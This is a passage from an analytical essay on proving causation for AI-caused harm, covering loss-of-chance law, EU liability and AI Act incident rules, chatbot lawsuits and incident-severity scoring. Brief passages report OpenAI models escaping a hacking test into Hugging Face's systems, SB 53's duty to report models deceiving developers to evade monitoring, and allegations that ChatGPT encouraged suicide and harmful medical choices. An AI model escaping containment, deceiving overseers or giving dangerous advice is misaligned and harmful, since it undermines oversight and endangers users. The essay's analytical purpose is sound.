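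Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family gets nothing, because Herskovits would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis (his chance of death was already 61%). The trial judge dismissed the claim on that ground, but the Washington Supreme Court reversed the decision. Two of its judges thought a jury could treat the delay as a cause of the death. Four thought the injury was the lost chance of survival, and the court adopted their view in *Mohr v. Grantham* in 2011.

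If the loss from an early death is worth $1 million, the usual proportional calculation is

(0.39 − 0.25) × $1,000,000 = $140,000

This figure is slightly odd for a patient who has already died. Of every 100 patients like Herskovits, 61 would die with a prompt diagnosis and 75 with a late one. If the delay saved nobody, it caused 14 of the 75 deaths. The chance that it caused any particular death is therefore 14/75, or about 19%, and compensation proportional to that chance would be about $187,000. The earlier, lower figure measures how much the mistake reduced the patient's chance of survival, as judged before anyone knew whether he would survive.

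The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), by three votes to two. A doctor had negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a lump under his arm was harmless. The lump was cancerous, and the delay in treatment reduced his chance of surviving disease-free for ten years from 42% to 25%. On the same valuation, a proportional rule would have given him $170,000. He got nothing for the lost chance because he probably would not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

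Gregg's case was weaker than Herskovits's in one respect. He was still alive when the Lords ruled, more than ten years after the mistake, so it was unclear how much of the feared loss had occurred. The majority also had broader objections. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the law treats a disease as having a definite course, and that when courts don't know that course, they rely on the burden of proof. Baroness Hale pointed out that a proportional rule would also reduce some awards. A patient whose chance fell from 90% to 30% now receives full damages, but would receive only 60% of them if defendants could also invoke the proportional rule.

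Lord Nicholls replied in dissent that losing a 45% prospect of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% prospect. If the law ignored the smaller loss, a doctor's duty of care would mean little to patients who are already likely to die, though they may need careful treatment most. This argument seems better than Lord Hoffmann's. If Pitcovski and Peet are right that the state of the world often leaves several outcomes open, a patient's 42% chance may reflect more than doctors' lack of knowledge.

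English courts do award damages for lost chances outside medical negligence. In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the organiser of a beauty contest failed to give a finalist a proper opportunity to attend the final selection, and she recovered damages although she might not have won. Courts use this approach when the outcome depended on what a third party would have decided. A person with a valid contract claim over an AI error that kept her off a shortlist could therefore recover a share of the job's value, while a patient who lost an equal chance of survival would recover nothing.

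Many US states accept some version of loss of chance, but others, including Texas, have rejected it. Courts that accept it often limit it to medical malpractice, as the highest court of Massachusetts did in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A patient may therefore be able to sue her hospital for a lost chance but not the company that supplied the hospital's AI system.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

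The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the burden of proof on the patient but makes it easier to meet. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Under the new directive, software is a product, so a company can be liable for a defective AI system even if it took all reasonable care. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

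The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also does not cover being rejected for a loan or a job, so an applicant rejected because a bank's AI system misread their income has to rely on other laws.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it continues to learn. If its very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A system that misses a tumour fits that description fairly well. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient cannot win just by comparing her outcome with what the best available system would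 have achieved.

The rules on evidence address much of the difficulty with missing records. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

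There are two ways to get a presumption of causation:

- The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving her case, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a causal link is likely.

The defendant can rebut either presumption. In version A, a late diagnosis is a typical result of a system that misses tumours, so a patient who has proved a defect would have a good case for the first presumption. In version C, the vendor could rebut the presumption by showing that the cancer was already incurable. In version B, if the court compares the defective system with a sound one, proving that the radiologist would also have missed the tumour would not help the vendor. The directive does not define a causal link, so national courts will presumably continue to choose the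 comparison and decide whether a lost chance counts.

An article on Mondaq describes two earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on proving defects and causation. In 2015 the court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017, in a vaccine case where there was no scientific consensus, it let national courts infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence. The first ruling may suit AI systems particularly well, because hospitals using the same version all run the same model.

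Under the directive, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce a company's liability, so the radiologist's reliance on the report is no defence for the vendor. The injured person's own fault can reduce the company's liability.

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after 9 December, which left out those launched on that day, and a correction in May 2026 added them. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the new rules. People cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, a patient would depend on judges interpreting the existing law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

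The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. The directive would have given only limited help to patients in cases like the missed tumour, because they would still have had to prove that the output caused their injury.

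### Chatbots and suicide

American courts now face these questions in suits against chatbot companies. AEI, a US think tank, notes that courts decide causation case by case in suits over suicide, because so many factors influence suicide. Plaintiffs also have to persuade courts that a chatbot is a product and that the US constitution's protection of free speech does not cover its output.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to TechSpot, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, gave him detailed instructions, and was a defective product. They argue that the conversations caused him to go from thinking about suicide to carrying it out.

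OpenAI denies this. Its lawyers told the court that a full reading of the chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). They said he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. They also blamed the harm on his misuse of the service.

The earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they do not show that he probably would have, since most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. This does not establish the parents' case, which depends on how much the chatbot increased the risk. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 people with the same history would die within a year without the chatbot, and 15 die with it. If the chatbot prevented no deaths, it caused 5 of the 15, so the chance that it caused any particular one is a third.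 A court could infer from these numbers alone that the chatbot probably caused a particular death only if it more than doubled the risk. If the chatbot prevented some deaths, as OpenAI's point about referrals suggests it might, it caused more than 5 of the 15.

Nobody has such numbers for Raine, and his chats are better evidence than an average would be. They could show whether his plans changed after particular replies, though his later messages were partly responses to the chatbot.

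The latest orders in these cases concern procedure. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases, including Raine's, in February 2026. The coordination order did not decide what caused the deaths. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that lawyers at a July hearing expected the total to rise from about two dozen cases to 50 or more.

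A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide, while a state case is about whether it contributed to the killing. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state one, because he had substantial doubt that the state case would resolve everything. The two cases raise different causal questions, since a jury could find that the chatbot strengthened Soelberg's delusions about his mother without finding that he would otherwise have lived.

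In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that a chatbot had led to her child's death. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury ruled on causation.

### Delayed care and dangerous medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida who survived a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded the embolism, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

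His complaint makes two causal claims that need different evidence. The first is that the advice delayed his treatment. To prove it, he has to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor, that the doctor would have recognised the problem, and that earlier treatment would have prevented the emergency. The second is that the advice helped to cause the clot. FindLaw reports that ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to keep resting in a recliner, and that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on the resulting immobility. If that is true, he still has to show that he would have moved around more without the advice, but not what a doctor would have found. OpenAI could answer that he was already too ill to move around more.

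An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care (CBS News, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026). This supports an argument that Winters was partly at fault, but it does not show that he would have suffered the embolism anyway.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of the drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. The parents will have to address the possibility that she might have stopped the drug without the chatbot's help, and the possibility that she might have died even if she had kept taking it, since people with epilepsy sometimes die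 suddenly while on medication.

Sam Nelson's death in 2025 may be a case in which several causes were harmful only together. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death* reports that he died from a combination of Xanax, kratom and alcohol. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by the kratom. If kratom and alcohol alone would not have killed him, the Xanax was a but-for cause, however much the other two contributed. The advice was a but-for cause only if he would not have taken the Xanax without it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

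Public authorities may be able to avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Consumer protection laws often let states seek penalties for deceptive claims without proving that the claims caused a particular person's injury.

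### What a developer pays under each rule

The choice of rule matters most to a developer whose errors mainly affect people who would have fared badly anyway. Suppose an AI system wrongly clears 100 patients with poor prospects, cutting their chance of survival from 39% to 25%, as happened to Herskovits, and 100 patients with good prospects, cutting theirs from 90% to 30%. Suppose also that each death is worth $1 million in damages, and that every family sues and can prove the system was defective. If the errors saved nobody, they caused 14 deaths in the first group and 60 in the second.

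| Rule | Poor prospects (75 die) | Good prospects (70 die) |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, on the balance of probabilities | $0 | $70 million |
| Proportional to the lost chance, paid only if the patient dies | $10.5 million | $42 million |
| Full damages whenever the error increased the risk | $75 million | $70 million |
| Value of the deaths that the errors caused | $14 million | $60 million |

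The all-or-nothing rule makes the developer pay for 10 more deaths than the errors caused in the second group, and for none of the 14 they caused in the first. If the developer could fix the errors in the first group for $5 million, it would save nothing in damages. Under the proportional rule it would save $10.5 million, so the fix would be worthwhile. That rule still charges too little, because patients who lost a chance but survived get nothing. Paying each family according to the probability that the error caused the death, 14/75 in the first group and 60/70 in the second, would produce the totals in the last row.

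Full damages for any increase in risk would give the developer a strong reason to fix the system, but perhaps also a reason not to sell it to hospitals that treat very sick patients. The developer would be paying for 61 deaths in the first group that would have happened even if the reports had been correct. If the system is better than the care those hospitals can otherwise provide, more patients would die without it.

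The EU directive could have the same effect as the first row or the third. Once the families had a presumption of causation, the developer would point out that 61 of every 100 patients with poor prospects would have died even after a correct report. The developer pays nothing if courts accept this as a rebuttal, but may pay for all 75 deaths if they require evidence about the individual patient.

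Loss of chance is easier to defend for AI systems than for a single doctor's mistake. When a doctor misses one tumour, the mistake may not have changed the outcome, and a 14-point drop in survival is a rough estimate from other patients. If an AI system makes the same error in 10,000 such patients, its developer can expect to have caused about 1,400 deaths, even though no family can show that theirs was probably one of them. The estimate still depends on survival figures that fit those patients, and comparable figures do not yet exist for chatbot users at risk of suicide.

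## Scoring the severity of AI incidents

Regulators and researchers who collect reports of AI incidents have to decide which ones are serious. A severity score can measure how bad the outcome was, how much worse the error made it, or how bad it could have been. These measures can differ widely, as the missed tumour shows. In version A, the patient died 18 years early because of the error. In version B, she died just as early, but the error made the outcome no worse than an unaided reading would have. In version D, she lost only a few hours, although the same error could have killed her.

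Most official schemes grade incidents by their outcome. They include an event only if the error contributed to it, but don't score how much it contributed. They either leave out what could have happened or put it in a separate category.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

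- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The draft guidance interprets "leads to" with a but-for test. A malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. The test removes only the malfunction, so the natural comparison is with the same system working properly. In version B, a correct report would have given the patient 18 more years, so the malfunction counts as a cause of her death even though the radiologist would have missed the tumour too. The words "in its concrete form" may also cover some cases of preemption. Without the heart attack, Batman would have died of a cannonball wound, which is a different concrete harm.

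Causation is indirect if, for example, a person acts on the system's output. In one of the Commission's examples, which is similar to the missed tumour, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician makes a wrong diagnosis because of it, and the patient suffers harm. The guidance excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A provider could argue that a radiologist who trusted a false report had made such an error, but it is easy to foresee that radiologists will rely on a diagnostic tool.

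Versions C and D would probably not count as serious incidents. In version C, the patient would have died at the same time anyway, and the guidance's examples of serious harm to health do not include going months without warning. They do include medical treatment that prevents a life-threatening illness, so a near miss could count if the error made emergency surgery necessary, but not if a second reader looked at the scan in time.

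The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires providers to report an incident as soon as they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of it. They do not have to establish what would have happened otherwise before they report. The draft guidance gives shorter limits for some incidents, such as 10 days for a death. Providers must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This notice helps preserve the evidence an investigator would need to re-run the system.

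### What the postponement changed

The reporting duty has little practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out most of their providers' obligations. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The regulation did not postpone the reporting duty itself, Article 73, which took effect in August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably requires few or no reports until the classification rules apply. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted that the Commission had not yet published its final guidance.

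The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products with the 2028 date. The delay should have limited effect on the reporting of a missed tumour, because Article 73 will require providers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Misread scans come under the EU's separate Medical Device Regulation, which counts incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health as serious. Version D could therefore qualify if the false report counts as a malfunction of the device.

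Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a different duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report patterns that they can reasonably connect to a serious incident, such as data on near misses. Providers therefore report near misses as background to an incident that met the threshold for other reasons.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

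### Incidents and hazards

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, draw a clearer line between actual and potential harm. Their definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. An AI incident is an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The types of harm resemble those in the AI Act, but the harm need not be serious. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Both terms have a "serious" version. A serious incident is an AI disaster if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed that community's capacity to cope.

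The words "use or malfunction" allow two comparison cases. In version B, the malfunction led to the patient's early death, but the use of the system did not. Either is enough under the definition, so version B is an incident. However, the definition does not distinguish degrees of contribution, so a death counts as a serious incident whether the system contributed slightly or was the only cause.

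Researchers have used CSET's harm framework to classify events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. They record whether tangible harm definitely occurred, whether there was an imminent risk of it (a near miss), or only a less immediate risk (an "issue"). They separately record whether the AI system was clearly linked to the harm, choosing "yes", "no" or "maybe". They can choose "yes" only if the harm might not have occurred had the system acted differently.

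That field separates the error's contribution from the outcome, but only coarsely. Researchers who work from news stories rarely learn what a clinician would have decided alone, so they would probably classify versions A, B and C the same way.

### California's law and US crash reports

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, has much higher thresholds. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers deaths and injuries that result from losing control of a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will materially contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than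 $1 billion of property damage.

The law includes a comparison with what people could do without AI. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. If someone builds a weapon using a model's instructions but could have copied them from a website, the law treats the instructions as having added no relevant risk. This can be wrong in a particular case, because the person might never have found or understood the website.

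One type of critical safety incident requires no injury. If a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, the developer must report it, provided the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has to prove that the deception changed an outcome, as with structural errors in a trial. However, an escape like the one that affected Hugging Face would meet the law's loss-of-control condition only if it caused death or bodily injury.

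Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Each report gives the highest alleged level of injury, from none to fatal. Companies have to report even if another driver was entirely to blame, so they can't leave a crash out by denying responsibility. But an injury rate based on these reports will include injuries that the automated vehicle did nothing to cause. It will also leave out near misses, such as when a vehicle runs a red light and narrowly avoids hitting a child.

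### The medication error index

Hospitals faced the same problem long before they had AI. In 1996 a council of US health organisations called NCC MERP adopted an index for medication errors, with nine categories:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm |
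| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | The error may have contributed to or caused temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | The error may have contributed to or caused temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one |
| G | The error may have contributed to or caused permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
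| I | The error may have contributed to or caused the patient's death |

If a hospital used this index for AI errors, versions A, B and C would probably all be category I. Their records can look identical, and a reviewer who sees a false report followed by a death from the missed tumour can hardly rule out that the report contributed. Because category I requires only that the error "may have" contributed, the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the radiologist would have seen, but a patient who lost 18 years is in the same category as one who lost none. Version D would be category B or D, depending on whether the false report had reached the patient and what her doctors had to do about it.

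The index includes near misses but does not grade them. A pharmacist who stops a tenfold overdose of a heart drug and one who stops a slightly low dose of a vitamin would both record the error as category B.

The table shows what each scheme records. None of them measures how much of the outcome the error added.

| Scheme | Outcome | The error's contribution | What could have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
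| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Four types of harm | Causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Not included |
| OECD | Incident, serious incident or disaster | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Hazard or serious hazard |
| CSET | Type of harm | Yes, no or maybe | Near miss or issue |
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Material contribution, for catastrophic risks | Some cases of deception |
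| NHTSA crash reports | Highest alleged injury | Not graded | Not included |
| NCC MERP | Categories C to I | "May have contributed to" | Categories A and B, without degrees |

### Near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how an incident develops. A hazard is a condition of the system, such as a tendency to miss a certain type of tumour. The hazard becomes a "situation" when the system comes into contact with the outside world, for instance when a hospital installs it. A situation can lead to a near miss or a harm event. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while Perset and Aranda count them as hazards, so two databases could publish very different numbers of incidents from the same events.

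Calling something a near miss requires a different counterfactual from the one used to measure harm. To measure the harm in version D, an investigator imagines the day without the false report. To judge how bad the near miss was, the investigator imagines the day with the false report but without the second reader, in which case the patient could have lost 18 years. But if the hospital scanned every such patient again a month later, she might lose only a month without the second reader. A claim about what could have happened therefore has to specify which safeguards would have failed.

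It also matters whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. If a second radiologist who reads every scan caught the AI's error, the hospital's procedure worked. But if a colleague caught it only because they happened to walk past the screen, the same error may harm the next patient. The two events have the same outcome and the same worst case, but only the second shows that the hospital has no reliable way to catch the error.

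Near misses are valuable because they can reveal a fault before it injures anyone, but people may be reluctant to report them if doing so could lead to a fine. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to help an industry learn and to hold companies accountable, because these goals call for different designs. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. An AI regulator could likewise require reports of serious harm and take near-miss reports through a separate, confidential channel.

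### Whether a risk of harm is itself a harm

Some philosophers think that imposing a risk on someone can harm them even if the feared outcome never happens. If they are right, the patient in version D suffered more than a delay of a few hours. The counterfactual comparative account implies otherwise, at least if being at risk is not bad in itself, because she ended up almost as well off as she would have been without the error.

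Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, sets out John Oberdiek's argument that it can. People have an interest in having enough safe options. If someone lays a trap on a path, that path is no longer a safe option for you, even if you take another and never learn about the trap. Similarly, relying on the hospital's report appeared to be a safe option for the patient in version D, but for a few hours it was dangerous.

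Rowe argues that risks are not harms. In one example, Beth points a gun at Adam, who doesn't know about it, and connects the gun to a bingo machine containing 20 balls. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes out, but another ball does. Rowe finds no time at which the risk could have harmed Adam. The risk exists only while the balls are tumbling, and someone who could predict the result perfectly would know then that Adam was safe. A guardian of Adam's interests with this information would pay nothing to remove the risk, whereas it would be worth paying to remove a harm. Beth still wrongs Adam, but on Rowe's view the risk does not set back Adam's interests.

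The argument about the guardian is less decisive than it looks. Someone who could predict the future would also pay nothing to insure a house that was not going to burn down. But insurance is worth having for people who cannot predict the future, and being safe from Beth's machine may be valuable in the same way. Rowe answers that a risk which depends on what people know exists only in somebody's mind, so it cannot interfere with Adam's interests. That is a good reason to doubt that Adam was harmed, but stopping Beth's machine is still just as important.

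An incident database can avoid taking sides by recording risk separately from harm. If it added them together, it could count the same loss twice in version A, where the patient first faced the risk of losing 18 years and then lost them. If the patient in version D learns about the mistake and spends weeks worrying about what else the hospital has missed, that fear is an ordinary harm and should be recorded with the outcome.

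### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. *When is using AI the rational choice?* describes how the taxi stopped but then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She was critically injured. Cruise explained in its recall notice the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to get out of traffic instead of staying where it was.

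The software's error was to move the taxi after the collision. The comparison case is the same taxi staying stopped, as it would have if the software had classified the collision correctly. The pedestrian would still have been injured by both impacts, but not by the dragging. Asking whether an attentive human driver in the taxi's place would have braked in time to avoid the second impact requires a different comparison case.

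Suppose, for illustration, that her injuries score 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the impacts alone would have scored 60. The error then added 30. But the human driver's collision added all 90, because without it she would never have been under the taxi. The two contributions add up to 120, more than the total injury, because the dragging required both the collision and the error. An investigator can report both figures but cannot treat them as shares of the blame.

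The table shows how the crash would score under several schemes. Some would not apply in practice, because the AI Act's reporting rules exclude motor vehicles and the NCC MERP index is for medication.

| Scheme | Score | Injuries that the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Serious AI incident | All of them |
| EU AI Act's definition | Serious incident, if the dragging did serious harm | Those that depended on the malfunction |
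| NHTSA crash report | Crash with a serious injury | All of them |
| NCC MERP, by analogy | F, G or H, depending on her treatment and recovery | All of them |
| Counterfactual harm, with the invented figures | 30 out of 90 | Those from the dragging |

NHTSA's injury field could have been the same if the taxi had not dragged her, because the impacts alone might have injured her seriously. Someone who saw only that field would have no reason to suspect a dangerous software fault, so the rest of the report matters. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over them.

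The potential severity was higher than the actual harm, since a taxi that drives off with someone underneath can easily kill them. The whole fleet ran the same software, and Cruise recalled all 950 vehicles. A fault like this deserves urgent repair even if robotaxis have fewer accidents than human drivers overall.

### A record with separate fields

An incident record could keep these measures apart. The following version is an illustration, not an existing standard. It has four fields:

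- Outcome: what happened to the person.
- Comparison case: what the outcome is compared with, and what would have happened in that case.
- Probability that the error made the difference: how likely it is that the person would have fared better in the comparison case.
- Potential severity: the worst outcome that the same error could plausibly have for a similar patient if nobody caught it.

Here is the record for the missed tumour:

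| Version | Outcome | Comparison case | Probability that the error made the difference | Potential severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death 2 years after the scan | Unaided reading: she lives 20 years | 100% | Early death |
| B | Death 2 years after the scan | Unaided reading: she lives 2 years | 0% | Early death |
| B, second entry | Death 2 years after the scan | Correct report: she lives 20 years | 100% | Early death |
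| C | Death 2 years after the scan, with less warning | Unaided reading: she lives 2 years, with months more warning | 0% for the death, 100% for the lost warning | Early death |
| D | Delay of a few hours | Correct report: no delay | 100% for the delay | Early death |

Potential severity is the same in every row because the system made the same error each time. A vendor deciding which faults to fix first could rely mainly on that column and on how often the error occurs. With the two entries for version B, the hospital can truthfully say that an unaided reading would have been no better, but the vendor still has to acknowledge that a correct report would have saved the patient.

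The probabilities are all 0% or 100% because the example specifies what would have happened. A real investigator would have only estimates. If detection and successful treatment each had a 70% chance, the entry would be 49%, or preferably a range such as 35% to 65%. If successful treatment would have given the patient 18 more years, the expected loss is 0.49 × 18, or about 9 years. The hospital files could be identical in versions A, B and C, so the investigator might have to write the same entry for all three.

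### Invented precision

The 49% entry is the product of two guesses, though it looks like a measurement, and hindsight may have inflated both guesses. Investigators should therefore record where each estimate came from. Blind re-readings by 20 radiologists deserve more weight than the opinion of one expert who already knew where the tumour was. Investigators should also be free to write "unknown".

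Multiplying the fields together into a single score would be a mistake, because incidents that need different responses can get the same score. An error that certainly killed one person and a near miss with a 1% chance of killing 100 people both come to one expected death. But the first requires an explanation to a family, while the second may require switching a system off that afternoon.

### Operators who argue harm away

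Operators usually hold the evidence and may choose the comparison case. A hospital could file version B with only the unaided reading as the comparison and enter 0%, which would be accurate but would make the event look harmless. To prevent this, a regulator could require every record to include a comparison with a correct output from the same system, even if the operator adds others. The duty to report should also depend on the outcome and the potential severity, not on the operator's estimate of whether the error made a difference.

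Reports from other people would help too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one system, but at least 10 others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the database and add information to another 7%. For a missed tumour, the patient, the radiologist and the vendor could each file an entry about the same scan. If the hospital put the probability at 5% and the radiologist at 80%, a regulator would know to examine that case.

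Hospitals still have an incentive to enter a low estimate if a patient's lawyer can use the record in court, because an entry of "80%" would be evidence against them. A regulator could keep the estimates confidential and publish only totals, but patients would then lose information they might need to bring a claim.

### Harm with no identifiable victim

The record works worst for errors that make many people slightly worse off. Suppose a fault in a bank's AI system lowers its loan approval rate from 50% to 49%, and 10,000 people apply. If the fault causes no extra approvals, 100 people lose a loan because of it. But the bank rejects 5,100 people in total, so the chance that the fault caused any one rejection is about 2% (100/5,100), and each of the 5,100 records would look trivial.

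The solution here is to file one record for the whole group, with an outcome of 100 lost loans. The OECD's definitions (Perset and Aranda) allow this because they include a "series of events" and note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The Commission's draft guidance is less helpful. It uses a wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect causation, but it would make a breach of fundamental rights reportable only if it significantly interfered with those rights on a large scale. A fault that rejected 100 applicants at random, without discriminating against any group, might not be a breach.

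A group record also requires someone to notice the fall from 50% to 49%, and usually only the bank has the figures. For some harms, nobody has comparable figures: if AI-generated news stories make people slightly less willing to believe accurate reports about an election, there is no list of victims and no good estimate of what people would otherwise have believed. An investigator could describe the stories and count the people who saw them, but would have to leave the probability field blank.
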